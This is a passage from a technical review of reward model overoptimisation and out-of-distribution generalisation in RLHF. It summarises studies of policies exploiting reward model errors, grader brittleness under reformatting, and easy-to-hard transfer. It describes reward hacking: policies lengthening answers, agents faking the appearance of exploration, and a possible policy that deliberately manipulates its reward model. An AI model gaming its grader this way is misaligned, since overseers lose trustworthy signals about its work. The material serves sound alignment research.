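| 0.05 | 22,026 | 69% | 0.844 | 0.156 |

Halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a minor problem into what the assistant usually writes. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's changes is only 0.01. But that figure counts each error according to how often the starting model produced the changes where it occurs. Training alters those frequencies, so low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so the shift would be less abrupt in practice.

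*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one. The paper attributes this to low variance in the scores. If the policy's current answers get similar scores, training has only a weak signal to follow, even if the scores rank the answers correctly. A developer with a fixed training budget could therefore end up with a worse policy by using the more accurate reward model.

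### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimisation. This would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

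They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the quantity that the penalty in the first section multiplies by its weight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The change in gold score followed

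$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain falls. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

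With the invented constants $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$, which reaches zero when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1=1.5$. The peak is at $d\approx4.5$, where the gain is $\beta d\approx1.8$. The gain returns to zero when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta=2.5$, at $d\approx12.2$. The next table adds invented scores from the small reward model, which rise by one point per unit of distance. This is a simplification, though Gao and colleagues found that these scores grew roughly linearly with $d$ at large distances.

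| $d$ | KL (nats) | Reward model's score | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | 16.0 | −1.7 |

For any positive constants, a policy on this curve loses all its gain at $e\approx2.7$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. For best-of-$n$, the gain is gone at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL.

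An ordinary developer has the first three columns but not the fourth. The reward model's score nearly triples between the peak and the point where the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold scorer that could judge as many outputs as they liked. For short changes, the company can get a rough version of the fourth column by asking reviewers to compare the assistant's current work with the starting model's. At fifteen minutes a pair, 200 comparisons take 50 hours. By the earlier estimate, a single comparison of two 20,000-line changes also takes 50 hours.

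The company can't find the peak on short changes and rely on stopping at the same KL on long ones. The KL of a text adds up over its words, so the same small shift in style produces a much larger KL in a long change than in a short one. The position of the peak also depends on the reward model's errors on the outputs being scored, and nobody has measured those errors on long changes.

### Why the true score falls

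A high score can overstate quality without making the policy worse. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both have bell-shaped distributions. Among answers with a given score, the expected share of the apparent advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Raising the score still improves the answers, but by half as much as the score rises. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot produce a curve that turns downwards.

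They attribute the downturn mainly to patterns that held in the training data but fail outside it. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments, even when people would have preferred a short answer. Under this explanation, $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model fails outside its training data, and it shrank smoothly as they made the reward models larger.

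More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and both peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, but it rests on only two sizes, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

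The gold scorer is a neural network built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the models it evaluated. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may be correlated with one another, in which case the results might not carry over to human judges. Their set-up also treats the gold labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, which a developer using human labels also has to deal with.

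### Do newer methods and models behave the same way?

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers (the win rate) as a stand-in for true quality. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

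In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used much newer models to measure how far a developer can optimize against a reward model, given the number of comparisons it was trained on. Their gold scorer was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and their reward models were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed Qwen3 model, used the reward model to select among them, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any strength of selection.

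That peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% when a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only 12%.

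Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit that explains this shape. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the allowed KL and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of answers in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the expected best of $m$ draws from a bell curve grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ can rise by about 2.3 nats, and raising it further risks overoptimisation.

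These results are a best case in some respects. The experiments used no human labels, and they only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can train a model to often write answers that would never appear in 8,192 samples. The theory treats the quality of different answers as independent, so a developer learns nothing from comparisons about an answer that was in none of them. For a prompt that calls for a 20,000-line change, where no candidate answer was ever in a comparison, the theory's limit on the gain is zero. The company hopes for more because real reward models do generalise, but it can't use the theory to predict how much more.

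### A bound for a policy that has moved

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the reward model to generalise and ask how wrong its average score can be once the policy has moved. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data. Then

$$\big|\text{average score}-\text{average true reward}\big| \;\le\; C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

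The fraction compares how probable a prompt and answer are under the current policy with how probable they were when the developer collected the data. If the policy hasn't changed and the prompts are the same, $C$ is 1. In the example of the discarded errors, $\sqrt{L}$ was 0.01. With the penalty weight at 0.05, bad changes are about 6,900 times as common as before, which makes $C$ about 69. The bound is then 0.69, and the actual gap between 0.844 and 0.156 is also 0.69. So one rare error that scores well is enough to reach the bound.

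The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite $C$. It also requires that everything the policy might produce had some chance of appearing in the training data. A policy that drifts during training can still meet this condition, because the starting model could in principle have written almost any short change. But the company's data never included requests for 20,000-line changes, so for them $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

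Even where it applies, the company couldn't calculate the number, because $L$ compares scores with true rewards and the reviewers supplied only preferences. Tang and colleagues still conclude that more labels can reduce $L$ and that labels on outputs close to the current policy's reduce $C$, though they don't derive how many labels to buy.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, which keeps $C$ down. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, regardless of the penalty, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers suspect this finding is sensitive to their training settings.

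If it holds generally, the penalty lets developers stop at any point on the curve but doesn't help them find the right one. In the example of the discarded errors, a weight of 0.1 is nearly harmless and 0.05 is disastrous, but the average score is higher at 0.05, so someone has to look at the assistant's changes to see that 0.1 is better. The penalty also restrains good and bad departures equally, so keeping a policy close to its starting point prevents improvements as well as errors.

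Common implementations weaken the penalty further. Developers estimate it from sampled answers and often cap the logarithm for each answer to keep training stable. A bad change that has become 6,900 times as common should contribute $\ln 6{,}900\approx8.8$ before weighting, but a cap of 5 reduces that to 5. The cap reduces the penalty most for the answers whose probability has risen most. Tang and colleagues show that more samples do not remove this mismatch and suggest loosening the cap as the number of samples grows.

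### What fresh labels can and can't do

Labelling the current policy's outputs attacks the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and training a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

With the invented constants, a single round out to $d=12.2$ ends with no gain, while splitting that distance into two equal rounds gives a gain of 3.4. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it implies that enough short rounds would bring unlimited improvement. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a gold scorer. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem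 never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise.

A cheaper option is to reuse the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy moves, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy has become more likely to write. This method clearly beat the standard ones on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting adds no new judgements. In the example of the discarded errors, the correction would depend on the two comparisons that happened to include a bad change, and if the reviewers had misjudged those two, reweighting would make the reward model worse.

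Robust training has a similar limit. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) trains the reward model for the worst case among all datasets within a set distance of the real one, by giving extra weight to the examples it currently gets most wrong. The resulting reward models were more accurate on average on two datasets not used in training, with marked gains on reasoning. This method prepares a reward model for a different mix of prompts, but reweighting can't prepare it for a kind of change that is missing from the data. Developers can also combine several reward models, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found reduces overoptimization.

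Fresh labels help only if the labeller can tell good outputs from bad. In the Atari experiments, the program that supplied most of the labels had access to the true score. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though labelling continued throughout training. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The reward model therefore learned to give high scores to the appearance of exploration, and agents got stuck repeating fruitless movements. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotators also penalised dying, which the game's score does not.

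Those annotators were watching clips less than two seconds long. If the company's reviewers can only skim 20,000-line changes, each new round of labelling will make the assistant better at producing changes that look good when skimmed.

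## How accurate are reward models on inputs unlike their training data?

Training pushes a policy towards answers that its reward model overrates, so overoptimisation experiments provide little evidence about how accurate the reward model is on answers that weren't selected for their high scores. Researchers measure that accuracy by training a reward model on one set of comparisons and testing it on a fixed set from a different source, where random guessing would get half the comparisons right.

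A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If a reward model trained on English data gets 65% of Korean comparisons right, it may have transferred badly, or the Korean labels may be so noisy that no model could do much better. More careful studies therefore train a second reward model on labels from the new setting and compare the two.

### Sixty-nine shifts

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually broad study of this kind. The researchers trained reward models built from LLaMA-30B, an open language model from Meta, on a few hundred examples of one kind of instruction and tested them on another kind, for 69 pairs in all. They compared this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. If a method fails on shifts that can be measured, it probably shouldn't be trusted on tasks that nobody can judge.

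Most of the ground truth came from ChatGPT. It wrote 24 of the datasets entirely, which GPT-4 then filtered, and 33 more mixed generated and existing text. In many of these datasets, ChatGPT had been asked to write the worse answer, so the label came from how the pair was made. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% on one dataset, where the task was to pick which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes.

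Six of the study's eight categories contain what Clymer and colleagues call extreme shifts, where the new examples look very different from the training examples, for instance because the skill, language or difficulty changes. Reward models did well on many of these. A reward model trained on Python problems got 84% of comparisons on US history right, which was 87% of what the same base model achieved when trained on the target task. On problems in an altered version of Python's syntax, the corresponding figure was 96%.

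The other two categories contain probing shifts, each designed to detect a particular wrong rule that a reward model might have learned. One prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model that had learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions would ignore the money. The results below are for reward models trained on ordinary tasks and tested on probing shifts.

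| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Requests for a deliberately wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt a model to echo the user | 94% | 97% |

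The last column shows that the base model could make these distinctions when given suitable labels, so a low score in the third column reflects a failure to learn the intended rule from the source task rather than a lack of ability. The last row shows a probe with a good result.

### The fifteen hardest

Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 of the shifts, chosen for variety and because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. They include shifts from easy code to hard code, from general instructions to logic puzzles, and from mediocre answers to good ones. The researchers compared seven ways of getting judgements from the same base model. Standard fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Two other methods changed only the prompt, one by adding worked examples and the other by training an artificial prefix.

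The remaining four use the model's internal activity. Mass Mean Shift, for instance, averages the activity that good answers produce, subtracts the average for bad answers, and treats the difference as a direction. For a new pair, it picks the answer whose activity lies further along that direction. If pretraining has already taught the model what it means to follow an instruction, as Burns and colleagues hope, a developer could extract that knowledge without altering the model.

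They scored each method by

$$\frac{A_{\text{source}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{target}}},$$

where $A_{\text{source}}$ is accuracy after training on the source task and $A_{\text{target}}$ is accuracy after training on the target task. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of a baseline with no preference training, which picks whichever answer the original language model finds more probable. A method that matched target training on all 15 shifts would score about 48%. Mass Mean Shift came first with 12%, standard fine-tuning scored 4%, and guessing scored −1%.

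Even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. Going by the published scores for each shift, the six were:

- judging which Reddit comment won more upvotes, after training on maths
- telling good answers from better ones, after training on poor ones
- respecting a request for a wrong answer
- rejecting common misconceptions
- a probe for human-like survival motives
- ignoring an offered reward

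The researchers picked these shifts because fine-tuning failed on them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often reward models fail in general, and it biases the comparison against fine-tuning. Across all the extreme shifts, the two methods tied. When training and test examples came from the same source, fine-tuning was more accurate (94% against 86%), so a developer who chose between the methods by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the hard shifts.

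The move from poor answers to good ones resembles what happens as a policy improves. The scores imply that the reward model fine-tuned to tell bad answers from worse ones picked the better of two good answers only about a quarter of the time. Another reward model was fine-tuned only on comparisons in which the better answer was shorter. When the better answer was longer, this model was almost never right, while Mass Mean Shift was right about 60% of the time.

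For most shifts, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target completely changed the result. But the preference for short answers persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. A few labels on long code changes might therefore fix the company's reward model or have no effect, and six comparisons would take 300 hours at 50 hours each.

Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probes. Even so, models of different sizes tended to succeed and fail on the same shifts. Over the 69 shifts, the accuracies of the 13-billion-parameter reward models had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the largest models. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.74. The sizes span only a factor of ten, so these results can't show whether a small model's failures predict those of a model a thousand times larger.

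### A preference for familiar text

Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models favour answers that resemble common internet text over answers that follow the instruction. People on the internet share misconceptions, fall for trick questions and take the $100. The baseline, which picks the more probable answer, made many of the same mistakes as the fine-tuned reward models. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model was right about 66% of the time on average, but it matched the baseline's choice 70% of the time.

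The cause is less clear. Probable answers are usually better, so a reward model could have learned from its training examples to use probability as a guide to quality. If so, it should rely on probability more after training on tasks where probability predicted quality well, but the researchers found only a weak correlation of 0.2. They suggest instead that a model more readily picks up on features that were common in its pretraining text, such as the voice of a helpful, agreeable person, though they describe their evidence for this as weak too.

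If the company's reward model has the same bias, it will give higher scores to code that looks like the code in thousands of public projects. Suppose a developer asks for a change that avoids the usual date library because it mishandles one customer's time zones. One candidate avoids the library with some awkward custom code, and the other uses it anyway. The reward model could well score the second higher, much as the LLaMA models scored a correct answer higher when the prompt had asked for a wrong one.

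Length makes this worse. The baseline averages the log-probability of an answer over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If a line of code has ten tokens and a fault makes 20 tokens less probable by 5 nats each, the fault lowers the average by 0.125 in an 80-line change but by only 0.0005 in a 20,000-line change. A fault caused by two edits far apart might not lower the average at all, because each edit looks normal where it stands. Copied code raises the average, because a language model gives high probability to lines it has just read. A fine-tuned reward model isn't bound to this average, and the experiments included no code changes of this length, so this is a prediction for the company to test.

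### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The trained policy contains an implicit reward for any answer, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is higher the more training has raised that answer's probability.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether this implicit reward is as accurate on new data as an ordinary, explicit reward model. They trained both kinds from three small open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. On held-out data from the same dataset, both kinds averaged about 77% accuracy. On five other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66% and the implicit ones 63.5%. The gap was as large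 as 7 points, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons. Implicit rewards also did worse when only one aspect of the data changed, such as moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles judged by the same labellers.

Both kinds of model lose ten points, which is more than the gap between them, and the loss varies widely between datasets. These are the accuracies of the explicit models with 2 billion parameters.

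| Trained on | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74% | 54% | 66% |
| HH-RLHF | 67% | 70% | 64% |
| UltraFeedback | 74% | 58% | 78% |

People supplied the labels for Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 supplied those for UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices predicted the choices of Arena's users as well as one trained on those users, though it had far more data (about 340,000 comparisons against 22,000). Yet training on one group of people barely helped predict the other group's choices, as the 54% accuracy shows. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to make an assistant harmless as well as helpful, so its raters may have rewarded caution that Arena's users disliked. If so, part of the loss comes from a difference in what people wanted, and even a perfect judge of Arena answers would lose accuracy on HH-RLHF. In the earlier theorem,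 $\lambda$ would then be large, because no single rule fits both groups.

### Other languages, untidy text and whole essays

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to improve transfer by using unlabelled examples from the target setting. This would suit the company, which has plenty of long code changes but no verdicts on them. The method, DIAL, trains a language model with two outputs. One is an ordinary reward, which learns from the labelled source comparisons. The other, called the critic, learns to tell source examples from target examples by the model's internal representations of them. The language model is trained against the critic, so it learns to represent the two kinds of text in ways the critic can't tell apart. If this works, the same boundary should separate good answers from bad ones in both settings.

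They tested it with a 2-billion-parameter model. The table compares it with a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels.

| Shift | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays (correlation) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

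Accuracy fell four points when the language changed, and DIAL recovered all of them. Wu and Choudhury also cite two 2024 studies in which reward models or preference training transferred well to languages absent from the preference data. Their own target examples were machine translations of Reddit answers that kept the preference labels of the English originals. The test therefore changed the language but not the preferences, and Korean readers of Korean posts might have chosen differently.

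The essay test is the closest example here to the company's problem. The training examples were fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a piece of evidence, 10 to 100 words long. The test examples were whole essays of 200 to 600 words, scored by human markers. If scores and marks follow bell curves, these correlations can be converted to accuracies comparable with those above. A correlation of 0.52 means picking the better of two essays about 67% of the time, 0.58 about 70%, and 0.86 about 83%. So using the unlabelled essays closed only about a fifth of the gap. A simpler method, which only added ordinary text prediction on the training fragments and never saw the whole essays, did about as well. Some of the gap may exist because a good essay is more than a set of good fragments, which is also a reason to doubt a judge of short code changes.

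Wu and Choudhury prove an upper limit on the error in the new setting,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W,$$

where $W$ measures how far apart the two sets of examples lie and $K$ how fast the reward can change from one example to a nearby one. Unlike the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, this limit has no term like $\lambda$. Matching the two sets can also go wrong even when one rule suits both settings. Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which the model lines up fruit in one setting with vegetables in the other and still learns the wrong rule. In the same way, DIAL could line up bad long changes with good short ones, and the company would see two well-matched sets of examples.

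Unlabelled examples can help a reward model handle new kinds of input. In one test, the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. A reward model trained on a single category learned to choose anything outside that category, so it did little better than guessing on new categories. DIAL learned the intended rule from the same labels plus unlabelled examples of the other categories.

### New prompts, new formats and graders that reason

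Public benchmarks provide more recent evidence, though developers can tune their reward models to do well on them. In RewardBench, the most widely used, a reward model chooses between two answers, and by early 2025 the best models scored 95% or more. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses new prompts, which people had typed into chatbots and no public benchmark had used. Each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, except in one section where several answers are correct.

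Scores fell by about 20 points. Much of the drop could come from the format, because random guessing now scores 25% instead of 50%. If its errors were independent, a scorer that prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The results by subject are more informative. The leading model in the June 2025 paper, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on maths and 66% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

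The method for establishing ground truth differs between these subjects. For precise instructions, a program checked each answer. For maths, the researchers took the answer that most models agreed on and verified every item by hand. People also checked every safety item. For factual accuracy, two language models agreed on the labels and people only spot-checked them, so a high score there partly measures agreement with other language models.

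Malik and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models as judges, which gives some evidence about graders that reason before they score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that works through a problem before replying, scored 90% on maths, 12 points above Skywork. It scored 62% on precise instructions, slightly below Skywork, and 81% on spotting off-topic answers, far below Skywork. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps most where a grader can work out the answer for itself, but Gemini is also a much more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Judges have improved since mid-2025, and the maths figures in particular are probably out of date.

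Higher benchmark accuracy has practical value. Across 113 reward models, the average score on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers on other tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences of style, shows a similar link for code and maths.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) keeps RewardBench's questions and labels and alters only the wording or layout, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. These include paraphrasing answers, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in code. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance under the more adversarial changes. Of the seven conventional scorers, the one that had been most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

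In RewardBench's maths items, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, because the model had partly been relying on the box to recognise correct solutions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applied the same alterations to reward models built from other base models and also reported large drops after minor edits.

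Three of the ten graders were language models that compare both answers in a single prompt, and they were no more robust than the rest. However, Wu and colleagues took each verdict from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B, so these results are weak evidence about graders that write out their reasoning first.

The brittleness is partly curable. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model of their own on human ratings $s$, and added a penalty for scoring an answer $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

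$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

On ordinary chat, the alterations lowered the standard version's accuracy by 15 points, but lowered the accuracy of the new version, trained with the penalty, by only 8. On code and maths the improvement was smaller, with a drop of 16 points instead of 21. The penalty also helped against alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. However, the new version was slightly less accurate on unaltered questions in every category.

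Tests like these don't require new judgments of quality. The company could rename the variables in two 20,000-line changes and check whether its reward model still ranks them the same way. If the ranking flips, one of the two rankings must be wrong. An unchanged ranking would prove little, because a reward model that ignores distant faults would also rank the changes the same way after renaming.

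### Which shifts do reward models survive?

How different new inputs look from the training data is a poor guide to how accurate a reward model will be on them. A reward model trained on Python exercises did well on questions about US history, though the two have almost nothing in common. Yet moving an answer out of a box, which changes only a few characters, lowered another reward model's accuracy by more than 20 points. These results make more sense if reward models rely on features that accompanied good answers in training, such as relevance, fluency, a sensible length and a familiar format. A model that does so would stay accurate on new inputs if those features still accompany good answers there.

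Most of the traits that accompanied good answers in the training data still do so in a new topic or language, since an off-topic or muddled answer is bad in Thai as well. They stop doing so when the prompt asks for something unusual, when the better answer is now the longer one, or when the raters want something else. For the company, scoring Rust with a reward model trained on Python is probably a mild change of topic or language, and a few hundred cheap comparisons would confirm it.

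The reward model's accuracy on the 20,000-line changes is harder to estimate. It will probably do better than chance, because clear names and tidy error handling are good at any length. How much better depends on how much of the variation in quality comes from distant faults. Suppose that local and distant faults vary independently and that distant ones account for three quarters of the variation. A scorer that judged local faults perfectly and missed every distant one would then have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and would pick the better of two long changes about two times in three. The essay scorer trained on fragments had about the same correlation, which could be measured because humans had marked the essays.

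## Does training on tasks people can judge carry over to tasks they cannot?

Human markers could still grade the whole essays in the essay test. No such grades exist for the outputs that worried Leike, so researchers use hard problems with known answers as a stand-in and keep those answers out of training.

### Easy questions as training data for hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked how much worse a language model performs if developers can only label easy questions. They used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and arithmetic word problems.

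They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how badly smaller models did on the question. For each measure, accuracy fell as questions got harder, but the measures correlated only weakly, so a question that is hard by one measure can be easy by another.

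The training methods were all light. One put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Another trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activity, and a third, QLoRA, fine-tuned a small number of added weights. These last two used 160 training questions. Hase and colleagues then compared three accuracies on hard questions: $E$ after training on easy questions, $H$ after training on hard ones, and $U$ with no training. The share of the gain that easy data recovers is

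$$\text{SGR}=\frac{E-U}{H-U},$$

which they call the supervision gap recovered. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy data recovered 80% of the gain.

For Llama-2-70B with examples in the prompt, the figure was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures. On the high-school and college questions, it was near 100% for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on easy arithmetic problems gave the weakest result, transferring less well to problems with many steps.

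Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, and do so about equally well for easy and hard questions. Trivially simple questions in the same format worked less well, so the easy examples did more than show the format of an answer.

Easy labels can be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave better results on the high-school and college questions once 10% of the easy labels were wrong, if hard labels were wrong twice as often. This supports the company's decision to train on short changes. If its reviewers are usually right about changes of 100 lines and often wrong about changes of 20,000, labels for long changes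 they only skimmed could make the reward model worse at judging them.

Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gain, and training on third-grade science still recovered 57%.

A model with a high recovery rate can still get many hard questions wrong, as in the example above, where it misses 42% of them. The models were also answering questions, mostly multiple-choice, whereas a reward model has to grade answers that another model wrote. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions had appeared in the pretraining text, in which case some of the apparent generalisation was memory.

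### Reward models trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly on MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained only on levels 1 to 3. Their main tool was a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. They combined it with an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right, to choose among solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5.

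Weighted voting was the best way to choose an answer. The policy writes many solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the final answer with the highest total score is chosen. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.7 each. A majority vote would pick 12, but weighted voting picks 15 because the scores total 1.4 for 15 and only 0.6 for 12.

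With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels. Models of that size trained on the same easy levels reached at most 46% by majority vote over 256 solutions. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, so the reward models were useful beyond the levels they were trained on.

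But weighted voting only works when answers can be counted, and no two 20,000-line changes will be identical, so the company would have to use best-of-$n$ instead. Sun and colleagues found best-of-$n$ less effective than weighted voting on mathematics and suspected that overoptimisation was the cause. For programming problems, they used best-of-$n$ with a reward model trained only on introductory exercises. Taking the best of 16 programs instead of a single sample raised the share of fully correct solutions from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems. These were short programs that each had to solve one stated problem.

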